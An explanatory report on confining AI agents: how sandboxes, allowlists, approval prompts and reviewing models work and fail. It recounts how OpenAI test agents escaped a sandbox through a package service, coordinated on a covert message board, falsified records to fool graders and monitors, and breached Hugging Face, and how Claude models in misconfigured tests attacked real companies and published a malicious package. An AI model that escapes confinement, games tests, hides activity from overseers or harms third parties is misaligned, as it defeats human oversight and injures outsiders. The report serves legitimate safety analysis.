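# Whether current AI agents can be kept confined, and whether developers are deliberately widening their access to tools

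## What it means to confine an agent or to give it tools

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out through a tool, reading the result and choosing again. A tool is anything the agent uses to read from or act on the world, such as a command line, a browser or a payment service. Many agents of 2025 and 2026 write software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, can edit files and start programs on a developer's own computer.

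To confine an agent means to keep its effects within the limits its operator set, whatever the agent tries. Confinement failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Why agents have so much access is a separate question. Developers may have chosen to provide it, users may have gradually widened it by switching off safeguards that annoyed them, or somebody may have left a connection open by mistake.

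The term "confinement" goes back to the computer scientist Butler Lampson. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the customer's data to its owner. Some leaks are obvious, such as a file left in the owner's directory. Others use channels that have to exist anyway. For example, the program could encode data in the bill its owner receives, or in how heavily it loads the machine. Banning all contact with other programs would close all these paths, but Lampson called that rule "quite impractical".

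A parallel debate was about whether people could keep a machine more intelligent than themselves "in a box". Eric Drexler, an engineer, had argued that people could confine such machines and still use their results safely. Vinge disagreed in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He called confinement "intrinsically impractical", because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would sooner or later offer them "helpful advice" that led to freedom (quoted in *satchlj's shortform*, a forum post). In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested this by playing the AI in two private text chats. The volunteer had to keep talking for at least two hours, and could earn $10 in the first chat or $20 in the second by not letting him out. Yudkowsky got out but would not say how. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence",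 which seems right for two conversations with secret transcripts.

Both sides of the box debate pictured a sealed machine and a decision about whether to open it. Coding agents, by contrast, had access to tools from the start. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code has access to the user's files, command line and network because a coding agent is of limited use without them. At launch, the main safeguard was that it asked for permission before writing a file, running a command or going online.

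### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *How tool use works*, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The programmer gives the model a description of the available operations. When the model outputs a structured request for one of them, such as running a program's tests, the surrounding software runs the tests and sends the conversation back to the model with the result added. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle and calls the software around the model the harness.

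The harness and the operating system under it determine what an agent can reach. A model can output a request to delete a customer database, but nothing will happen unless the harness offers a tool that can delete things and runs it under an account with permission to delete them. OpenAI's documentation for Codex lists three settings. In the first, Codex can only inspect files unless the user approves more. In the second, it can also edit files and run routine commands inside the project folder. The third, which OpenAI named "danger-full-access", removes the file and network boundaries. Third parties can also restrict what an agent reaches. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, released tools that run the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or Pi so that every command reaches only the folders and network hosts that the user allows.

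A command line counts as a single tool, but it lets the agent do anything the account running it is permitted to do, and a more skilful agent gets more out of it. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The software limits what the agent can do, but the model's skill affects how much of that access the agent uses and whether it finds a flaw in the limits.

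### Barriers, approvals and training

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, programs and networks an agent's actions can reach. *Application Sandboxing*, a set of lecture notes (Krzyzanowski, 2020), describes two ways to build one. A container gives a program its own restricted view of the files, the other running programs and the network. Rule-based sandboxing leaves that view unchanged but checks each request to the operating system against a policy, which might allow a program only to read text files in one folder. A virtual machine provides more separation than a container because it runs its own complete operating system. Egress control restricts what can leave the sandbox over the network, usually by blocking every destination that is not on a list of permitted ones, called an allowlist.

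Barriers of this sort are hard limits, meaning they work without the agent's cooperation. Some apparent barriers work only if programs cooperate. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a prototype that tried to block network access by changing settings that networked programs normally consult. Many ordinary programs followed the settings, but any program that ignored them could still connect. Wiesen called this protection "advisory", and OpenAI replaced it with firewall rules that Windows enforces on a separate user account.

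A hard limit can still have flaws. Krzyzanowski's example is the sandbox of the programming language Java, which looked simple to build but had new bugs appear for over twenty years. Anthropic found that the established isolation software in its products held up, while a network filter it built itself failed. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds that a sandbox gives complete protection only if every relevant effect passes through it. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox in Claude Code covers shell commands (commands typed at a command line) but not the agent's built-in file and web tools, which follow separate permission rules. Blocking shell commands from reading a file therefore doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening it.

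With an approval prompt, the agent must wait for a person to allow a single action before taking it. The harness can enforce the wait strictly, so the weak part is the person's judgement. Anthropic's users approved about 93% of prompts, and gave them less attention the more they saw. A model can review the actions instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's version with 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing model, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

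A reviewer with a 99% approval rate isn't necessarily lax, since many of the actions that cross the boundary are ordinary network calls or small scripts. The important measure is the share of harmful actions that get past it. Anthropic says its own reviewing model catches roughly 83% of "overeager" behaviors before they execute, so it misses about one in six.

Training changes what an agent tends to do, as do the standing instructions and filters that developers add around the model. But training, like approvals, works only some of the time. In a prompt injection attack, an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. On a benchmark of these attacks, Anthropic reports that attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. These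 rates are low, but an attacker can often try again.

Other safeguards are still needed alongside barriers, because a barrier allows every action inside the permitted area, including harmful ones. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent that tampers with a program inside the project folder, and the user's editor later runs that program outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on training to guard against this.

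### A constructed example: the web shop

In a hypothetical case, an online shop runs on software built partly from packages, which are ready-made components that other people publish on a public package service. The owner wants an agent to update the packages and repair a test that has started failing. One of the files the agent will read contains a prompt injection with instructions to send out anything valuable the agent can find.

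| Setting | Can read | Can change | Can send | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | Text the owner pastes into the chat | Nothing | A reply to the owner | The owner installs harmful code from the reply |
| Sandbox without network | A copy of the shop's code | That copy | Finished work, to the owner | Sabotaged code gets past the owner and goes live |
| Sandbox with an allowlisted package service | The copy, and whatever the service offers | The copy, and whatever the service lets visitors alter | Any request the service accepts | The shop's code leaks out, or a malicious package comes in |
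| Developer's laptop with stored passwords, no sandbox | Everything the developer can read, passwords included | The developer's files and, with the passwords, the live shop | Anything, to anywhere | Theft of the customer data, or destruction of the shop |

If the agent has no tools, the owner has to copy text back and forth and do the update by hand. In the sandbox without a network, the agent can repair the test, run it and try again, but it can't download the new packages, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledges for Codex's default. The injected instruction to send data out fails because there is no network connection. The agent could still do the work badly, for example by weakening the test to make it pass. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task by means its designers did not intend.

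With the package service on the allowlist, the agent can finish the whole job, but confinement becomes difficult to reason about. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for agents, calls allowlisting by network address "necessary but not sufficient", because an attacker's service can share an address with a legitimate one. Data can also leak through the intended destination. Anthropic's office-work agent, Claude Cowork, has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, and an outside party reported that a planted file could make the agent upload a user's documents to those servers, into an attacker's account. Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a destination permits everything one can do there. Like Lampson's bill, such a destination is a channel that the program needs for its work and that can also carry data out.

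Companies can restrict such channels without closing them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's internal policy, which lets Codex contact expected destinations, blocks certain others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

On a laptop, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, although the agent's permission rules still apply. When a user turns the sandbox on, its network allowlist starts empty, but shell commands can still read most of the machine, including the files where developers commonly keep passwords and access keys. Codex's default sandbox keeps the network off and also leaves most files readable. OpenAI's reason for leaving them readable is that software build tools need files from all over the machine, and a stricter rule would break ordinary work.

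In February 2026, Anthropic ran an exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one of its steps had the agent send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, training and filters had nothing unusual to catch, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented the theft. Keeping secrets away from the agent altogether is a stronger safeguard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) describes an OpenAI toolkit that separates the harness from the environment where model-written code runs, and keeps credentials out of that environment.

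Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. In the web shop, the blast radius is far larger on the laptop than in the sandbox with a package service, though the job as stated needs nothing the laptop adds. People use the laptop because everything is already installed there. Rebuilding a developer's working environment inside a container takes effort, as OpenAI notes, and some tasks depend on tools that run only on the original machine.

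### Escape, misconfiguration and granted access

Suppose the shop's code turns up on a stranger's server. If the agent reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in the sandbox, that was an escape, because it defeated a barrier that was in place and switched on. If the person who built the sandbox had left the network on, believing it was off, that was a misconfiguration, and the agent could make an ordinary upload without defeating anything. If the developer had given the agent open internet access on purpose, the upload used granted access.

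Only an escape is evidence of how strong a barrier is. A misconfiguration is evidence of how carefully people check their barriers, and harm done through granted access bears on the decision to grant it. An agent may run the same commands in a misconfigured sandbox as in one with intended internet access, so people can't tell the two apart from a log of its actions alone. They also need a record of what the operator meant to allow.

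Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic writes of the Cowork leak, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company had opened the connection on purpose, but nobody had meant to allow uploads to strangers' accounts. This seems closer to granted access, though Anthropic misjudged how much it was granting. Approvals can also be hard to classify, but when a user allows a command to run outside the sandbox, the user has granted the agent access, even if they barely read the prompt.

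None of these labels implies a motive. Anthropic has seen its models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task, which fully counts as an escape but requires no wish to be free.

### What would show that developers widen access on purpose

Evidence that developers are deliberately widening access has to come from their decisions, including their stated aims. Anthropic, for example, writes that a year earlier it would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. It adds that what is lost by not deploying agents weighs heavily in favor of adoption, as long as products can be made safe. A changed default is also evidence, and probably stronger evidence than a new option, because it affects everyone who never opens the settings.

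Shipped features also count, but they need careful reading, because the same feature can let an agent stop for permission less often and also restrict what it can access. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%, but commands inside the sandbox had no network access by default. OpenAI's reviewing model likewise removes most interruptions, but it is a restriction for a user who would otherwise have turned off every limit.

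Users' habits don't count as evidence of developers' intent. Trębacz and colleagues report that people frustrated by constant prompts switch Codex to full access, where the environment enforces no rules. OpenAI built that mode deliberately, but each switch to it is the user's decision. If a company measures a habit and then designs its next product around it, that design does count as evidence of intent, because the company made it knowing how users behave.

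Mistakes don't count as deliberately widening access either. Leaving a test environment connected to the internet by accident is careless at most, unless the people responsible learned of the connection and kept it open.

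## OpenAI's agents break out of a test and into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, including some datasets that developers use to test their own models. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into the systems behind Hugging Face's website. Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that the agents were its own.

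Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and an outside investigation, both published on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The three researchers, who worked for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that test AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. They also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they write that they can't rule out that it misled them.

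### The intended barrier

The test was ExploitGym, which Willison (2026) credits to researchers at UC Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute, UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State. Each task gives an agent a program with a reported flaw and asks it to turn that flaw into a working attack. The agent proves the attack worked by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from the system running the program. OpenAI runs the test with its cybersecurity filters switched off to measure the most a model can do.

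Each agent had its own container with a command line and other tools. The container had no direct connection to the internet, but the agent could install packages through Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory inside its research network so that the sandboxes wouldn't have to contact public package sites themselves. This setup had the same weakness as the similar allowlisted package service in the web-shop example, because the agents could reach a service that could connect to the internet.

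OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but many sandboxes also used the same login for the package service. Wijk and colleagues add that Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate, so an agent installing a package could notice others doing the same.

### From the first notes to the restart in July

The trouble began in training, two months before the intrusion. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and the process strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible task. It tried to break through the package service to fetch the files. It failed, but left a file of its own in the service.

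On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The login that OpenAI had given the agents to download packages also let them write to the service, so none of this required a flaw.

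By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the package service to reach the internet, helped by information from the board. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. The activity continued through June. On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over the service.

A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. They advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

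That changed only when heavy traffic from the agents took down the package service late on 4 July. The next day, staff found an administrator account that no employee had made. They took the service offline, removed the shared login from new work, blocked the paths the agents had used and started a fresh copy, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July.

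The repair held for less than two days before agents found another way through the same service. According to OpenAI's log of events, the rebuilt service went online early on 6 July, and agents reached a public website through it just after midnight on 8 July.

### The intrusion

The restarted runs involved tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack to a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. They attribute about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use in a version with more safeguards.

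On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a new message board in the package service by asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had taken part and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They were a small share of the agents running, but they organized themselves quickly. Some handed out assignments, and others warned against experiments that had crashed. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began signing their messages cryptographically.

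The agents worked mainly on cheating, and according to Greenblatt (2026), within four hours they had found a way to work out the flag for any ExploitGym task without attacking anything. They didn't submit the flags right away because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and took it to mean that a grader would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way. Nearly everything they did next, including attacking another company, was an effort to fool this grader. OpenAI ran no such check, and Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have had a perfect score immediately.

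As part of that effort, some agents built easier versions of the target programs and tried to get them swapped in. Others worked on falsifying the record of their own actions, and others still set up scripts that, after the agent had finished, would report back on how the grading worked. Such experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so coordinators recruited agents that had little working budget left or had already ruined their own chances of success. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached some results that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, though they also found plenty of confusion, broken agreements and wrong theories.

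Meanwhile, on 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that surrounded their containers, a second failure of the sandbox. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent got out through the package service instead.

The agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of earlier test runs that could contain clues about the grader. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working access keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent extracted internal information from a Hugging Face server. Other agents then stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. Roughly 700 agents took part in total, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started.

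By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, they went from one compromised server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets, took passwords and keys for internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed the agents, but they don't know. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI's security staff played no part in ending the attack because they hadn't noticed it.

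Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, an alarm about OpenAI's own network finally exposed the agents. Agents from another unreleased model had found keys that earlier agents had left in the package service, and that day agents took over machines in OpenAI's research cloud and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI staff began to shut down the ExploitGym runs the same day. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face keys among the agents' files and compared findings with Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same keys. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July. The company later shut down the research model and began wider changes to its test environments and rules, which a later section describes.

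### Why the agents went so far

OpenAI classes the behavior as reward hacking, which the agents had learned in training could work. In one example, an agent had to rebuild software that it could query but not see. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a full reward, so training made such behavior more likely. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had become more common over training runs that helped to produce the research model.

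OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, and the test then gave it tasks it couldn't do. ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no OpenAI model has ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Unsolved tasks aren't necessarily impossible, but according to Wijk and colleagues, the test's designers estimate that in 30–40% of the tasks the specified flaw can't produce a working attack. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work on a task, and in this test it had given some of them far more time than its products offer.

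The agents' cooperation was also partly a trained habit. OpenAI trains its leading models to divide up work through an official messaging tool, and it believes the habit persisted when the tool was switched off. In one training run, unauthorized messages stayed about as common throughout, but serious ones, such as those that passed data to other agents, rose sharply. The July agents had also been trained during the weeks when the first message board and the unintended internet access existed, so it is less surprising that they rebuilt both so quickly.

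OpenAI ran the agents without most of the safeguards its customers get. It left out the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work, the standing instructions for Codex to stay within bounds, and the model that reviews risky actions. The test was meant to measure what the models could do, and the filters would have hidden that. It's less clear that the test required removing the other safeguards.

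Finally, some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs before the outage in early July. One team had seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, and the staff on call had seen the board on 27 June. But OpenAI writes that when its staff dealt with the outage, the existence of the board and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. If the people who approved the restart had been told this, they would have known that blocking one flaw would not stop the agents from looking for others.

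The two accounts differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. Early coverage, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, described an attempt to steal the answers to a test, and OpenAI's report describes it similarly. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak. It classed the main motive as understanding or reaching the grader for about 60% of them, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the sorting in detail, and they warn that the two motives often blur. In both accounts the agents were trying to get a score, and neither shows any sign that they were seeking freedom or trying to harm Hugging Face for its own sake.

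Many of the agents recognized that the attack went beyond their task. One explained why it carried on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused outright because it judged the activity on Hugging Face to be malicious. Others objected only to particular actions. One had a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it for that, but kept exploring with its stolen access. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request a private dataset. A third agent vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person to gain access, though neither of the two seems to have objected to the hacking.

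No agent told a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others reasoned that they had nobody to report to, though they didn't look for a way. Refusals this rare offer little protection in a group, because one agent's discovery was available to every other agent on the board within minutes.

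### A badly built sandbox, or a new capability?

Some security practitioners blame the sandbox. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, asking who had designed OpenAI's sandbox procedure. He called the agents' access to a caching proxy "entirely unnecessary". A caching proxy is a server that fetches outside files and keeps copies of them. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticizes the supervision. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that he thinks OpenAI relied on a single assessment at the start of the test, when it should have reassessed the agents each time they gained a new ability.

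A harsher criticism is that OpenAI was advertising. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins described the company's first statement as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI has an obvious motive, since it sells AI models and benefits when people believe they are formidable. But Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own and announced it before OpenAI knew of any connection, so OpenAI can't have staged or invented the attack.

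OpenAI presents the incident mainly as evidence of what its models can now do. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it was "unprecedented" and marked "an important moment for AI safety", and the technical report calls the abilities the models showed "a critical shift in the security landscape". The phrase "warning shot" comes from outside OpenAI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) used it and reported researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. One of the three outside investigators also called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal opinion on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

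Much in the record supports the critics. Agents that OpenAI had equipped to attack software, with their filters off, could reach a package service that had a path to the internet. Many sandboxes shared one login to it. On 19 July, agents took over the machine running the service with the help of a publicly known flaw that overdue maintenance had left unfixed. After the incident, OpenAI took three measures that did not depend on anything it learned in July: it removed the package service from these sandboxes, initially blocked all outgoing connections, and required every agent to run in a small virtual machine.

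But bad design doesn't explain how the agents got through. Several of the flaws they used in the package service were previously unknown, so installing every available update wouldn't have protected against them. The agents found a new route within two days of a repair. They also broke out of their containers, which had nothing to do with the package service, and got deep into the systems of a second company, whose defenses OpenAI hadn't designed. Keys that users had carelessly exposed helped them there, though human attackers routinely start with the same advantage.

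Marcus argues in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the test "stacked the deck" to show how bad things could be, and that guardrails would hopefully have prevented the attack in ordinary circumstances, but he still considers the pressure on cybersecurity serious. He is right that the agents were freer to attack than a customer's would be. That affects how often we should expect such an attack, but it matters less for judging the sandbox's strength, because switching off a model's filters doesn't weaken the sandbox.

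Surprise might be a fair excuse for May, when OpenAI could reasonably have thought that its agents wouldn't find a way through a commercial package service. It is a weaker excuse for the restart on 7 July. By then, agents had reached the internet through that service and taken full control of the service itself, and OpenAI put a repaired copy back in the same place. The technical report mentions existing security tests and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, but doesn't describe anyone trying this on the sandbox beforehand. The Stack also relays a Financial Times report that earlier tests had shown models could escape their environments, and that OpenAI had been warned that its approach to training might lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

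So new capability explains the first break much better than the last one. The July intrusion was an escape rather than a misconfiguration. The message board is harder to classify, because the first one used permissions that OpenAI had granted, but for a purpose it hadn't imagined, much like the bill in Lampson's example. OpenAI chose to switch off the filters and provide the package service, but it didn't choose to give the agents internet access. The agents widened their access themselves. OpenAI came closest to knowingly accepting this on 27 June, when it let a run continue after staff had seen what the run was doing.

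The evidence also doesn't show that confinement is hopeless. When an agent tried to reach the internet directly on 9 July, the network controls stopped it. The sandbox that failed had a complicated, shared piece of software in its boundary. A sandbox without any such service would have been harder to escape, although agents that can break out of their containers would presumably have attacked whatever barriers remained.

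### What OpenAI says would have stopped it

OpenAI makes several claims about how its other safeguards would have performed, but it reached them after it knew what to look for. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine the safeguards, which were outside the scope of their investigation, though they think the missing filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. The company reports that this tendency can drop by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's customer products, compared with the bare setup it uses for research models. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and "can drop" suggests a best case, not an average. Even if the figure is accurate, a hundredfold reduction offers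 less protection in a run with tens of thousands of agents than in a single customer's session, because one success posted to a shared board helps every agent.

OpenAI also replayed some of the July sessions to the reviewing model it offers Codex users, and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. That seems plausible, since the agents often wrote down exactly what they were doing.

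OpenAI had monitored models' written reasoning (chain-of-thought monitoring) mostly when employees used coding agents, and much less during research runs like this one. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This calls for some caution, because the agents put a lot of work into falsifying the records that such a monitor might read alongside the reasoning. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues, who hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they wrote theirs, found falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, or about 7%. These entries were small and obvious trials, and the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. Both statements could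 be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one it handed over, but the published accounts don't make clear whether they did.

Somebody also has to act on an alarm. OpenAI's staff received an accurate one on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, but concluded that the run could continue. The company's new rules address this, at least on paper. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

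## Claude models reach real companies through test environments left online by mistake

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking its own tests for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three cases in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them on 30 July, and in September the company added a fourth, from January. The test environments were connected to the internet, although Anthropic believed they weren't, so Claude didn't need to break out of them.

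### A hacking exercise with the internet left on

According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the contractor Irregular, which tests the hacking skills of AI models for several developers, built all four exercises. Each was a capture-the-flag challenge like those in OpenAI's test, with a made-up scenario and a flag that the agent had to find by breaking into a target machine. Like OpenAI, Anthropic ran its models without the filters that customers get, but with their ordinary safety training. In each run, one copy of Claude worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

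Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but didn't say which systems belonged to the exercise or where Claude could look for the flag. The machines Claude worked with did have internet access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew about it until the review in July.

The false statement probably did some harm of its own, because an agent that believes it is offline can easily assume that any real website it finds was built for the exercise. Realistic details don't show that a site is real, since test designers add them on purpose. Anthropic thinks that Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had mentioned the connection, and that it probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope.

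### What each model did

In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. It spent most of its time attacking the intended target without success, then searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with nearly the same name. The model attacked this business in four runs of the test. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded users' email addresses, read their data, deleted an account and copied chat histories, and it stopped only when the site no longer responded. Anthropic found that in all four runs the model recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. In two of them, it decided that the business must be part of the exercise.

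Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, read in its test environment that the fictional company's staff would install a certain package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It set out to publish a malicious package there for them to install. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, and a phone number to get an email address. It tried to find money for a number, failed, and eventually found an email service that didn't require one. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One of these systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

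Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then wrongly concluded that the internet around it was fake, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It was still preparing another package when the session timed out.

The third case involved a research model that Anthropic uses internally and considers about as capable as Mythos 5. After 24 hours, the test environment automatically shut down the machine the model was attacking. The model went looking for its target, reached the internet and ran many checks to see whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets, assumed the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants, and broke into one company's application, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. Later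 it recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and ended the attack.

In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked out its target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. The model recognized that the task had become impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times. It also found the route to the internet that the research model would use months later, and got into an outside organization's machine, where a file contained an administrator's password. It collected more logins, changed settings to make the machine easier to access and read one person's private information. The model treated the machine as part of the exercise almost throughout, and raised the possibility of an unrelated owner in only 1% of its reasoning.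 It stopped when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

### Two searches through old transcripts

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic says it wanted to disclose quickly and had too many transcripts to read, so it relied on an AI agent to search them. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that had also been online. Staff found these in August while collecting files for an outside investigation by METR, and discovered the January incident among them.

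The company then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts, including some from training and from many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This scan found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. That is fairly reassuring, although a model did the judging here too.

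By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations then known to be affected, and neither had noticed anything. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, praised the review to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, but was concerned that nobody seemed to have monitored the tests as they ran. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that laws requiring companies to report incidents apply only once the company knows about them, and that few developers could afford a search on this scale.

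METR's investigation was initially planned to last eight weeks, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the hacking investigation. METR (2026) wrote on 31 August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

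### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (Alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what its developers want.) It argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. Its newest model stopped when it learned the systems were real, which the company took as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better.

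On 9 September Anthropic took much of this back. It wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was Claude's own statements. It still held that the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment, but it now also blamed two faults in the models. One was "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on. The other was "recklessness", a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when that could do harm.

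The revision is based mostly on experiments with the transcripts of the first three incidents. Researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, changed something in it or added a question, and had the model continue from there many times.

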